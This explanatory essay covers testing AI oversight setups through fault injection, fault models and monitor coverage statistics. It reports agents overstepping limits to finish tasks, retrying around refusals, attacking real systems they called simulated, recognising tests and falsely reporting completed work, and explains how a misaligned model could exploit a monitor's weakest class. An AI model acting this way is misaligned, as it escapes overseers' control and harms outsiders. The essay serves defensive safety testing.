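The offline monitor had concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the model was in a simulation. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. In the internal research model's case, the monitor then flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both ways and investigate if either version raised an alarm, though it would probably get more false alarms.

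A monitor can catch an incident even if it flags only a small share of the actions, since one flag can be enough. The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them would produce about 19 flags. Anthropic still thinks the monitor would probably have missed this incident. Perhaps a few scattered flags would have looked like false alarms, or a second filter would have removed them. Testers should therefore count how many incidents reach a person, as well as how many actions the monitor flags.

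Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) introduces newer live monitors that block an action, end the task and alert a human. Anthropic reports that the monitors catch these incidents reliably, though its engineers built them to detect this kind of escape.

### Agreement with employees' reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. One way to check such a monitor is to see whether it also flags the cases that employees report. Any reported case it doesn't flag is a miss, but flagging all of them is only weak evidence that the monitor misses little.

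Employees report too few cases to measure a monitor's miss rate precisely. Suppose they report 20 and the monitor flagged all of them. Even if those 20 were a random sample of all misbehaviour, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. A bigger problem is that reported cases aren't a random sample. Employees notice deleted files and strange messages, which a monitor should also detect easily. Both may miss a subtle weakness in a program that appears to work.

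An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 obvious cases and 100 subtle ones, and the monitor flags 95 of the obvious cases and 20 of the subtle ones. Employees report 20 cases, all obvious, of which the monitor flagged 19. The monitor's coverage is 95% when measured on the reported cases, but 57.5% across all 200.

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases both sides missed. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For a monitor, the formula is:

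total cases ≈ (cases the monitor flagged × cases employees reported) ÷ cases found by both

Harlan Mills's estimate of remaining software bugs works the same way, with planted bugs in place of the marked animals. In the example above, the formula gives 115 × 20 ÷ 19, or about 121 cases, but there were actually 200. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that cases employees notice are no easier for the monitor to find than other cases.

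For a sound estimate, both lists would need to cover the same agents and period and use the same definition of misbehaviour. Somebody would have to confirm each case and match cases across the lists. Employees would also have to report cases without having seen the monitor's alerts. Even then, the company should estimate obvious and subtle cases separately, because mixing them makes the estimated total too low.

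A random sample of sessions, read carefully by people who don't know the monitor's verdict, would be better than employees' reports because it removes the bias towards sessions where something visibly went wrong. Readers may still miss subtle harm, and they would have to read a lot. If one session in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, finding 20 cases would mean reading about 200,000 sessions. For rare behaviour, planting cases is probably the only practical way to get enough examples.

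### Models that recognise tests

Another weakness of replays and simulated tests is that the model may notice them, which can bias the results in either direction. It may do things it would avoid in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake, or behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both in a larger test with 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 1% or less for three newer Anthropic models. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate under real conditions may be lower than 32%. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Their lower rates may therefore be partly due to recognising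 the test.

A score of zero can also have different causes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

Testers can't solve this by discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also mentioned one while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a later figure for simulation awareness, which OpenAI published in September 2026, of 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model called its surroundings simulated. This seems right, because a model that behaves harmfully when it takes its surroundings to be simulated is dangerous whenever they are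 real.

Planting the behaviour avoids part of the problem. If a script performs the forbidden action, the tester can measure whether the safeguards respond even if the agent suspects a test. The action should sit in an otherwise ordinary session, like the cases planted for human reviewers.

### Three drills for live oversight

A replay leaves out the staff on duty and the channels that carry alerts to them. Software companies test both with chaos engineering, the planned disruption of live services. Netflix popularized the method with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a chaos experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service and predict how the disruption will affect it. They then disrupt a small part of the system and stop if the effects exceed an agreed limit.

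The prediction for a safeguard should include whether it fails open or closed. A safeguard fails open if the activity it guards continues when the safeguard stops working, and fails closed if the activity stops too. An electric lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which is right for a fire exit but wrong for a vault. If agents keep working after their monitor has crashed, the monitor has failed open.

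Failing closed is safer for harmful actions, but every outage then interrupts useful work, and annoyed staff may look for ways to switch the monitor off. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading and drafting but hold actions that can't be undone until the monitor is back. The 2026 incidents suggest that the system should also pause the whole session, instead of refusing one action at a time, if an agent starts looking for another route to its goal. Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's refusals in replays, and the internal research model attacked outsiders after losing its target.

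A company could run the following drills with a dedicated test agent that has invented data, no internet access and no real passwords. A script makes the agent's account copy an invented customer list into a forbidden folder, so the fault is certain to occur and nothing of value can leak.

| Drill | What the tester does | Good response | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor unavailable | Disconnects the test agent's monitor for ten minutes, then runs the script | The copy waits, and someone learns that the monitor is down | Whether the copy went ahead, and when someone noticed the outage |
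| Alert delayed | Lets the monitor flag the copy, but holds the alert for 15 minutes | The session pauses without waiting for a person, or a backup alert arrives | How much the script could do before anyone could stop it |
| Log missing | Hides ten minutes of the test agent's log from the investigators | They notice the gap and reconstruct the copy from other records | Time to notice the gap, and any steps they got wrong |

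The disruption should affect only the test agent, and real agents should keep their normal protection. The drill leader needs a separate way to stop the script, an immediate copy of every alert and an untouched copy of the log. If a real alert arrives, the leader should end the drill so that staff don't mistake the alert for part of the exercise.

Testers should also vary the disruption. A monitor that returns an empty answer may be more dangerous than one that is plainly offline, because the surrounding software might treat the empty answer as approval. Testing alert delays of one, five and 15 minutes would show how much delay the setup can withstand.

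In the third drill, investigators should start from an independent list of the sessions that ought to exist, such as billing records. A search of the log can't reveal a session that was never logged, and Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search because it had overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

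## Fault models for misaligned and compromised AI

Testers can inject only the faults they have thought of, so every test depends on a fault model, a statement of which faults are possible, including where they arise, what they do, how long they last and whether anyone intends them. The Delta-4 team assumed that electrical faults would strike a controller's chips, while the Xen researchers assumed an intruder who had already corrupted the hypervisor's memory. The table compares the seven cases so far. Its fourth column describes the fault being imitated, because the injection itself was always deliberate.

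| Case | What testers injected, and where | What activated it | Does it imitate a deliberate act? | Safeguard under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-4 network | Wrong voltages on the chips of one controller | Traffic that used the affected circuit | No | The controller's self-checks and the network protocol |
| Software bugs | Missing or wrong code in databases and other programs | An input that reached the altered code | No | The developers' tests |
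| Xen hypervisor | The corrupted memory that a break-in leaves behind | The intruder's next steps | Yes | Barriers between virtual machines |
| Human reviewers | False weapons, tumours and advice in the normal workload | A person looking at the case | Yes for weapons, no for the rest | The reviewer's attention and judgement |
| Planted behaviours | An unwanted tendency in a model's weights | A conversation on the right subject | Either: sabotage or careless training could cause it | An auditor and its tools |
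| Failing tools and damaged weights | Partial data, false reports and flipped bits | A call to the tool, or a calculation with the damaged weight | No | The agent's own checks and a monitor |
| Incidents of 2026 | Changed facts in the record of a real incident | The model continuing from that point | Partly: models broke limits in order to finish a task | The model's restraint |

In most of these cases, the fault stays the same however the safeguard responds. The exceptions involve people or capable models. Airport testers devise harder methods once officers consistently catch the old ones, and Mythos 5 often tried to get around refusals during replays. A fault model for AI therefore has to allow for faults that change in response to the safeguard.

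### Classifying the faults

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, such as hardware or software and permanent or temporary. These would give 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. In one of their examples, an attacker heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past its security. This is an external, human-made, malicious hardware fault.

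Five of their dimensions are especially useful for AI oversight: origin, location, persistence, intent and capability. Origin and location are fairly simple to apply. A fault may enter during training or use, and it may lie in the model or in something the model depends on, such as a tool. Persistence matters because retrying may resolve a timeout but won't fix a flaw in the weights.

Intent is more complicated because Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between malicious faults, mistakes, and deliberate decisions that turn out badly. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake, and AISI's had it through a deliberate decision that turned out badly. According to Avižienis and colleagues, people often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after it has caused a failure.

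A misaligned model doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the categories depend on what the developers intended. They presumably didn't intend the misalignment, so the model contains a non-malicious development fault, much like a coding mistake. Yet it may behave like the corrupt insiders whom Avižienis and colleagues list among intruders. Testers should therefore record the intent of whoever caused the fault separately from any aim behind the model's actions.

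In the original scheme, Avižienis and colleagues use capability to distinguish a competent person's accident from the error of someone who lacked the competence for the job. They don't apply it to malicious faults, but for AI that is where it is most needed, because an agent's abilities determine how much harm the safeguards have to withstand.

Fault models for AI need two more dimensions, dependence and adaptation. Dependence is whether copies of a model share the fault. A flaw from training affects every copy, unlike a flipped bit in one server's memory, which affects only one. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause related faults, and warn that they tend to produce similar errors that the detectors in use can't tell apart. Adaptation is whether the faulty behaviour changes in response to the safeguard.

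| Class of fault | Where it comes from | How long it lasts | Do copies share it? | Does it adapt? | What the overseer must detect or contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool | An accident outside the model | Often until the tool recovers | Yes, if they use the same tool | No | Wrong data, before anyone relies on it |
| Damaged weights | An accident inside one copy | Until someone reloads the model | No | No | Unusual actions by a single copy |
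| Reckless agent | Training, with no aim of doing harm | Until the developer retrains the model | Yes | It works around obstacles | Actions beyond its authority, and new attempts after a refusal |
| Hijacked agent | An attacker, through something the agent reads | Until staff remove the hostile material | Any copy that reads it | The attacker may | Misuse of permissions that the agent holds legitimately |
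| Misaligned model | Training, against the developer's wishes | Until the developer retrains or replaces it | Yes | Possibly, even in advance | Harm that occurs when the safeguards are weakest |

The table leaves out capability because it varies within every class. The reckless agent is the main reason to treat intent and adaptation separately. In several of the 2026 incidents, a model adapted by looking for another way to reach its goal, without clear intent to harm anyone, although engineers usually associate adaptation with attackers.

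### From stopping to arbitrary failure

For a safeguard's design, a fault's effects matter more than its cause. *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems* (Walter and Suri) describes an "onion" of failure types in which each layer includes all the milder ones inside it. The mildest failure is a stop that every other component can detect, and the worst is arbitrary, or Byzantine, behaviour. The table applies this ordering to AI agents and adds one intermediate type.

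| Assumption about the agent | What it might do | What the defence costs |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | Crashes halfway through a task, and everyone can tell | A spare agent or a person to take over |
| It omits | Pays 197 of 200 invoices and doesn't mention the rest | A separate list of what should have happened, and time to compare |
| It gives wrong but bounded output | Pays the wrong refunds, but never more than $100 each | A limit that the agent can't change, plus some small losses and some refused legitimate work |
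| It behaves arbitrarily | Does anything that its abilities and permissions allow | Independent checks on whatever it reports, and containment that works without its cooperation |

The bounded assumption comes from *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, by Prata, Rela and colleagues. They flipped random bits in a computer that was multiplying large tables of numbers. In 25.9% of runs without special checks, the result was wrong by more than a small tolerance. They then added a row and a column of sums to each table and had the program check that the sums still matched after the multiplication. This cut the rate to 1.8%.

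Some errors still got through because they altered the data before the sums were calculated or after the check, or made the program skip the check. The researchers attached a code that would reveal any later change to the data. They also made the program run the check twice, building part of an expected number each time it passed. Whoever read the results would reject a file without that number. In 9,768 further runs, no result was wrong by more than the tolerance, although 1.5% were wrong by less.

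A company could protect refunds in a similar way, with a payment service that rejects any refund without proof that the amount was checked. The limit would also have to apply to the total refunded, since a thousand wrong refunds of $99 would cost $99,000. Unlike a random bit flip, an agent might look for a way around the check, so the check should run where the agent can't alter it.

Byzantine failures are harder to detect because the faulty component can send different information to different recipients. In an example from Walter and Suri, a node should report the value 50 but sends 30 to one neighbour and 70 to another. Both neighbours accept the message because any value from 0 to 100 is plausible, and they can detect the error only by comparing the values they received. An agent might likewise tell a reviewer that it will delete ten old files, then send the file system a list of a thousand.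 Each message could look acceptable on its own, so an overseer has to compare the two.

Protecting against arbitrary failures takes more equipment than protecting against crashes. *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) describes GUARDS, a computer design for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. GUARDS used four units if they might fail arbitrarily, three if they might fail arbitrarily but authenticated their messages, and two if they could only crash.

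Designers can save resources by making different assumptions about different parts of a system. Delta-4's designers allowed for arbitrary failures in the host computers but assumed that the controllers would fail only by stopping. According to Powell, MAFTIA later did something similar, with a small tamperproof component in each machine. For AI, a company could assume that an agent may do anything, but that a small gateway handling all its actions will either enforce the permissions correctly or block everything. Engineers can test a small program far more thoroughly than a language model. They can also inject faults into the gateway to check whether it fails as they assume.

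### An agent and a monitor built on the same model

A company might build an agent's monitor from the same model as the agent, which conveniently lets the monitor understand whatever the agent can do. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse the general case, where a "primary" program does the work and a "checker" looks for its errors. They observe that engineers tend to trust checkers, partly because a checker is often simpler than the primary and does a different job, so the two seem unlikely to make the same mistakes. That argument is much weaker when the agent and monitor are the same model.

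Suppose an agent carries out 8,000 familiar tasks and 2,000 unusual ones. It does harm in 1% of the familiar tasks and 10% of the unusual ones, or 280 tasks in all. The monitor is also less reliable on the unusual tasks, where it misses 50% of harmful actions, compared with 5% in familiar tasks.

A tester who planted harmful actions evenly across the tasks would measure a miss rate of 14% and expect the monitor to miss about 39 of the agent's 280 harmful actions. The monitor would actually miss 104, or 37%, because most of the agent's harmful actions occur in tasks where the monitor is weakest.

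Popov and Strigini conclude that a checker's coverage can't be defined without specifying the program, or at least the range of programs, it checks. They also show that improving the checked program can make the whole system worse. For example, an agent's developers might fix a fault that causes 50 harmful actions a month, all of which the monitor catches, but accidentally introduce one that causes ten, none of which it catches. The agent would then misbehave less often, but ten more harmful actions would get through each month.

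When an agent and its monitor share weights, flaws in those weights could be worse than a shared difficulty with unusual tasks. A single unwanted tendency from training might lead the agent to take a harmful action and the monitor to approve it. For that fault, the agent and the monitor are effectively one component, so running more copies of the monitor would not help.

Testers can measure how much a shared fault weakens the monitor by running the same tasks in two arrangements. In the first, they plant the behaviour only in the agent and use the ordinary model as its monitor. In the second, they use the altered model for both. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in the first arrangement and 60% in the second, the shared fault accounts for the other 50 percentage points. Testers should repeat the comparison with several methods of planting the behaviour. Until a company has made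 this comparison, it should assume that the monitor catches nothing when the fault is in the shared weights, and make sure that permissions can contain the harm.

A monitor built on another company's model should be more independent, but testers would still have to check, because two language models that learned from much of the same text may share misconceptions. Popov and Strigini report that experiment and theory have both shown that the assumption that separately written programs fail independently is unfounded. Engineers had hoped that such independence would let a vote among the programs remove most errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption with 27 independently prepared versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

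Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify assuming failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software requires. Most AI monitors are far less reliable than that, so a test could at least reveal a large dependence between failures. Checks that use neither model, such as a row count, also reduce this problem.

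### How likely the assumptions are to hold

A safeguard can fail because it handles an expected fault badly, or because a fault occurs that its designers assumed to be impossible. Powell introduced the term assumption coverage in 1992 for the probability that the faults which really occur are of the kinds the fault model assumes. In simplified form, his formula is:

Pr(system works) ≈ Pr(system works | assumptions hold) × Pr(assumptions hold)

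The formula leaves out cases in which an assumption fails and the system works anyway. Apart from those cases, the system can't be more dependable than its assumptions. If a monitor catches every harmful action that comes from an honest mistake, but 10% of harmful actions come from something else, nobody can justifiably claim that it catches more than 90%.

One assumption is broader than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. A broader assumption is always at least as likely to hold, but a system that relies on it needs more equipment. Powell illustrates this trade-off with ten-hour missions and units that each fail about once in five years. The table gives the approximate number of system failures per billion missions that his model implies, with a column for each assumed share of unit failures that are simple crashes.

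| Design | 99% are crashes | 99.99% are crashes | 99.9999% are crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units, built to survive one crash | 4,600 | 98 | 53 |
| Three units, built to survive two crashes | 6,900 | 69 | 0.7 |
| Four units, built to survive one failure of any kind | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Seven units, built to survive two failures of any kind | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If 99% of failures are crashes, adding a third unit to the crash-only design makes the system less dependable, because the extra unit might fail in a way the system can't survive. If 99.99% are crashes, the two-unit crash-only design is more dependable than the four-unit design. The four-unit design makes a safer assumption about failures, but it has more units that can break and still survives only one failure. Avižienis and colleagues likewise warn that cautious assumptions require more complex safeguards, which can reduce dependability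 overall.

The last two rows make no assumption about how a unit fails, but they assume that units fail independently. According to Avižienis and colleagues, assumption coverage includes both whether a failed unit behaves as expected and whether units fail independently. Seven copies of an AI model that share a flaw may fail together, and so give no more protection than one copy.

Engineers can sometimes estimate assumption coverage for hardware from how past units failed. Gärtner (2003), in *Byzantine failures and security*, points out that this coverage is much harder to calculate when attackers cause the failures. Veríssimo and colleagues add that relying on a probability for how many parts will be faulty at once is risky, since one attack can hit them all. A misaligned model poses the same problem even without an attacker, because every copy may have the same aims.

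The trade-off between a narrow and a broad fault model is therefore hard to calculate for an AI agent. If a company assumes that its agent makes only honest mistakes, a fairly cheap monitor may be enough, but the assumption fails if the model is misaligned. The assumption that the agent may do anything within its permissions is much more likely to hold. If those permissions are wide, however, the company might need a person to approve almost every action, and reviewers with too many requests tend to approve everything. The broad assumption becomes more practical if the company reduces the permissions. An agent that can only read one folder and write drafts can't do much harm, even if it does the worst it can.

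### Random faults and strategic ones

Opinions differ on how far tests of AI safeguards should assume the worst. One view is that random faults can't represent a model that chooses when to misbehave, so testers must assume the most harmful behaviour within the model's abilities. Popov and Strigini's analysis supports part of this view by showing that a change in the mix of faults or tasks can in principle move a safeguard's coverage to any value between zero and one. They consider the extremes unlikely in ordinary use, but a model that chooses when to misbehave would be changing the mix on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that probabilistic evaluation of security against intentional faults was either infeasible or gave insignificant results, because it had no accepted basis in probability theory.

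The fault model should include only actions within the model's abilities, because no safeguard could pass a test against a model that could break any encryption and guess every password. Testers can set a reasonable limit by measuring how well the model performs at full effort on harmless tasks that use the relevant skills. They should add a margin, because the measurements may miss some of what the model can do.

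The opposing view is that the failures seen so far have mostly been careless or accidental. Agents have summed half a table, reported flight changes that never happened, and attacked real systems that they had described as simulated. A company that spends its whole budget testing for hypothetical sabotage might never discover that its monitor accepts incomplete data.

A setup that survives tests with a simulated saboteur may still fail when an AI makes an accidental error. The worst-case fault model includes the milder ones, as in Walter and Suri's onion, but a test includes only a few examples from the class, and a tester who imitates a saboteur has no particular reason to choose an accidental arithmetic error. A monitor may learn from such tests to look for signs of bad intent, which an accidental error doesn't have. Worst-case testing covers accidents better when the safeguard is containment.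 A gateway that prevents an agent from sending any data outside the company works whether the agent is malicious or confused.

A record of mostly careless failures is weak evidence that strategic ones won't happen. People discover failures through the traces they leave, and a strategic failure might leave few. Newer models may also be able to do things that the models in the record could not.

Armknecht, Verbauwhede and colleagues describe a seminar discussion in which security researchers said they usually preferred worst-case assumptions but admitted that they often used weaker ones. Walter and Suri argue that a design based on a single type of fault will be either too optimistic or too pessimistic, and they recommend choosing a mix of faults of different severity.

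A mixture seems right for AI too, as long as testers don't combine the results into one score. Much of the disagreement disappears once testers specify what they want to claim.

| Claim | Faults to inject |
|---|---|
| The setup would catch a repeat of known incidents | Close copies of those incidents, with varied details |
| The monitor catches a given share of accidental failures in service | Tool faults and honest errors, sampled in the proportions that occur at work |
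| The setup stops a reckless agent | Tasks that the agent can't finish within its limits, with chances to try again after a refusal |
| A hijacked agent can't get customer data out | An agent that uses all its normal permissions to try |
| The agent and its monitor don't fail together | The same planted behaviour in both, compared with the agent alone |
| The setup would contain a misaligned model | The most harmful behaviour within the model's measured abilities, at the safeguards' weakest moments |

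Success against one type of fault gives only limited support for a claim about another. A monitor that catches 99% of accidental failures might still miss most deliberate ones, and containing an agent that tries to steal data is no evidence that anyone would notice a wrong total in a report.

Even the ranking of two safeguards depends on which faults are injected. Popov and Strigini see no general reason why the product that copes best with injected software bugs should also cope best with its own real ones. In experiments by Just and colleagues, injected faults gave fairly good rankings of sets of software tests, so such rankings have some value. But if a monitor does better than another only on accidental faults, a company should not choose it for protection against misaligned models.

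A company can specify which faults its oversight setup must withstand even when nobody can estimate how likely those faults are. Avižienis and colleagues describe this practice in aerospace, where a specification might read "fail-operational, fail-safe", meaning that the system must keep working after one fault and reach a safe state after another. A company could require its oversight setup to contain any one compromised agent while the other agents keep working, and to prevent customer data from leaking even if an agent and its monitor fail together. Testers can then inject those faults and check whether the setup meets the requirements.

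## How to make a coverage claim

After testing a safeguard, testers usually report how well it did as a single percentage. The same results can give very different percentages, depending on which faults people expect in service. In an invented example, a company tests a monitor against four kinds of harmful action. For each kind, it runs 300 tests in which the agent actually takes the action, and counts how many the monitor misses.

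| Harmful action | Tests | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files outside its task | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Uses a password it wasn't given | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Sends customer data to an outside address | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Hides a weakness in a program | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The monitor missed 75 of the 1,200 actions, or 6.25%. This average weights the four kinds of action equally only because the company ran the same number of tests of each. Another 300 file deletion tests without a miss would have lowered the rate to 5% without improving the monitor.

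Suppose that file deletion makes up 85% of the harmful actions in service, and the other kinds 5% each. Weighting the miss rates by these shares gives a much lower figure:

(0.85 × 0%) + (0.05 × 1%) + (0.05 × 4%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 1.25%

But if a misaligned model worked out where the monitor was weak, it could limit its harmful actions to hiding weaknesses in programs, and the monitor would then miss 20% of those actions.

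All three figures are correct. The 1.25% figure applies to accidents, provided the shares are right, and the 20% figure applies to a model that chooses how to do harm. It's hard to think of a decision for which 6.25% is the right figure, though a hurried reader would probably take it from the table.

Even 20% may underestimate the miss rate for a model that chooses which type of weakness to introduce. The 60 misses could all involve the same type, such as a flaw in how a program checks dates, and a model that introduced only that type would evade detection every time. Finer classes would reveal the problem, but each would contain fewer tests, making the results less precise.

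### Weighting the classes

In this approach, called stratified sampling, testers run a fixed number of tests in each class and weight the results afterwards. If the company had drawn 1,200 harmful actions at random in the proportions that occur in service, only about 60 would have been hidden weaknesses. The margin of error for that class would have been about ten percentage points, compared with four and a half for 300 tests. Stratifying also lets the company change the weights later without running new tests.

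The weights will probably need to change, because nobody has good figures for how often AI agents do each kind of harm. If file deletion made up 70% of harmful actions and the others 10% each, the weighted miss rate would be 2.5%, twice the earlier figure. Popov and Strigini quote Cukier, Powell and Arlat, who studied stratified sampling for fault injection and warned that without knowing how faults and activity are distributed, "one cannot make any meaningful statement about the coverage factor of a system". A company that lacks this information can still report the miss rate for each class, along with the weighted rate under several plausible sets of weights.

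The weights have to be shares of the harmful actions, which may differ greatly from shares of the work. Popov and Strigini show what goes wrong when a tester measures coverage on each type of task and weights the results by how common the tasks are. In terms of an agent and its monitor, their formula is:

Pr(harm gets through) = Pr(agent does harm) × (1 − average coverage) − covariance

The covariance is negative if the monitor does worse on the tasks where the agent is more likely to do harm. In the earlier example of an agent with familiar and unusual tasks, the covariance accounts for the gap between the 39 misses the tester expected and the 104 that occurred. A tester usually doesn't know even the sign of this term, so an estimate that leaves it out could be too high or too low.

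Researchers at the University of Virginia discuss a similar bias in *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on the instrumentation and control systems of nuclear plants. They suspect that weighting every fault equally usually makes a safeguard look worse than it is, because engineers design safeguards mainly for the faults they have seen most often. The invented monitor fits this pattern, since its miss rate is 6.25% with equal weights but 1.25% when weighted. But the researchers knew of no study that had checked whether real systems behave this way, and a model that avoided the well-covered kinds of harm would reverse the pattern.

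### How much 300 tests can show

The monitor caught all 300 file deletions, but its true miss rate for them may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 tests without a miss is (1 − p)^300. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5% is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The bounds for the other classes are about 2.6%, 6.4% and 24%, so a cautious company would report that the monitor misses up to 24% of hidden weaknesses.

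The bound on the miss rate for file deletion matters even though the monitor never missed a deletion, because deletions make up 85% of the harmful actions. They add nothing to the weighted miss rate of 1.25%, but if the monitor's true miss rate for them were 1%, the weighted rate would be 2.1%.

High coverage takes many tests to establish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report calculates that 1,000 tests without a miss show coverage of at least 99.77%, with 90% confidence. Its rule of thumb for showing 99.9% is at least 1,000 tests, but that is too low. By the report's own formula, it would take about 2,300 tests at 90% confidence and 3,000 at 95%, all without a miss. The Delta-4 team had more than 4,000 activated faults, and its interval was still a third of a percentage point wide.

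These formulas assume that every test is independent. Suppose the company wrote only 30 file-deletion tasks and ran each ten times. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same task, the nine repeats add no information. The company then has 30 independent tests instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The truth usually lies somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians, who have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, use this formula:

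effective number of tests = number of tests ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between runs of the same task, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always agree). With r at 0.3, the 300 runs give as much information as about 81 independent tests, and the bound is 3.6%.

The company can't estimate r from the file deletions, because every run had the same outcome. It can learn more from the hidden weaknesses. If they also came from 30 tasks, and the 60 misses came from all ten runs of six tasks, then r is one. If the monitor missed two runs of every task, r is about zero. But r may differ between kinds of harm, so a cautious company would count the 30 tasks rather than the individual runs when it calculated the bound for file deletion.

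Tests can also be related because one person wrote all the tasks, or because one model generated them from the same template. Running 300 different tasks once each is therefore usually better than running 30 tasks ten times each. Repeats are still useful for measuring how much the verdict on one task varies.

### Faults outside the tested classes

More tests reduce the sampling error, but they reveal nothing about kinds of harm that the company didn't test. To allow for these, suppose the company puts its assumption coverage, the chance that a real fault is of a tested kind, at 0.9. Against a model that picks the weakest tested class, where the monitor catches 80%, the coverage it can count on is:

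0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

The monitor might also catch some or all of the untested kinds, so the true figure could be as high as 82%. Replacing the measured miss rate of 20% with its upper bound of 24% lowers the guaranteed figure to about 68%.

The company can use this calculation to decide what to do next. In this example, fixing the monitor's known weak spot could raise the guaranteed coverage more than broadening the tests. If the monitor missed only 4% of hidden weaknesses, the guaranteed coverage would rise to 86%. Testing every possible fault without improving the monitor could raise it to 80% at most.

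The 0.9 is a judgement, though, and it means something different when a model chooses how to do harm. For accidents, it can be the share of harmful actions that belong to the four tested classes. A model that looks for gaps might use only an untested class, even if accidents of that class are very rare. For such a model, 0.9 has to be the probability that the model has no better option outside the four classes, which is much harder to justify.

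The results also depend on how testers produce the test cases. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured miss rates from 0.5% to 23% for one AI monitor across different methods of making the cases.

### Two layers of protection

A company might add a second safeguard to catch what the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a separate filter misses 20%, and either can stop an action on its own. It's tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 2% get through. But that is true only if the misses are independent:

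| How the misses overlap | Harmful actions that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The filter catches everything that the monitor misses | 0 |
| The misses are independent | 2 |
| The filter misses everything that the monitor misses | 10 |

The individual miss rates are the same in all three rows, so testing the layers separately can't show which row is right. In the last row, the filter adds no protection.

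Safeguards usually miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this point about separately written versions of a program. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

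Suppose 10% of harmful actions are hard to recognise. The monitor misses 82% of these and the filter misses 83%, but they miss only 2% and 13% of the others. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both layers miss about 7% of all harmful actions, more than three times the 2% given by multiplying the overall rates.

The company can avoid the assumption by running both layers on the same harmful actions and counting how many get past both. If 21 of 300 do, the joint miss rate is about 7%, and the usual bounds apply. The mix of hard and easy actions still has to match the one in the claim.

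*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) discusses the same problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and its builders had to show that it would fail no more than once in a thousand demands. If the secondary system were equally reliable, nobody could conclude from this that both would fail together only once in a million demands.

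The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, however, so it might have no design flaws at all. Littlewood and Rushby suggest estimating the probability that it has one. A flaw in the secondary system doesn't make the primary more likely to fail on a particular demand, so multiplication is valid here, provided both probabilities are known:

Pr(both fail) ≤ Pr(primary fails) × Pr(secondary has a flaw)

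With a 1% chance of a flaw, the result is at most one failure in 100,000 demands. This bound is cautious because it assumes a flawed secondary system would fail every time the primary did. In practice, people have to estimate both probabilities, and Littlewood and Rushby warn that a person's beliefs about the two may be linked.

A company could apply the same argument to a monitor and a small gateway that enforces an agent's permissions. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the gateway has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, at most 0.5% should get past both. But this assumes the agent's actions don't depend on whether the flaw exists. An agent that searched for a flaw would use it if there was one, and would pick actions the monitor misses. The company could then rely only on the 95% chance that there is no flaw.

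### Higher coverage with more failures

People often compare safeguards by their coverage, which can lead them to choose the worse one. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) demonstrates this with a tiny program that stores "Hi" in memory and then prints it. The program runs for eight steps and uses 16 bits of memory, so a single bit could flip in 128 combinations of time and place. In 48 of them the program prints the wrong text, which makes its coverage 62.5%.

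The researchers then added four steps at the beginning that do nothing. This raised the number of combinations to 192, but the same 48 caused a failure, so coverage rose to 75%. The program was no safer than before, because the extra steps only added time during which a flipped bit does no harm.

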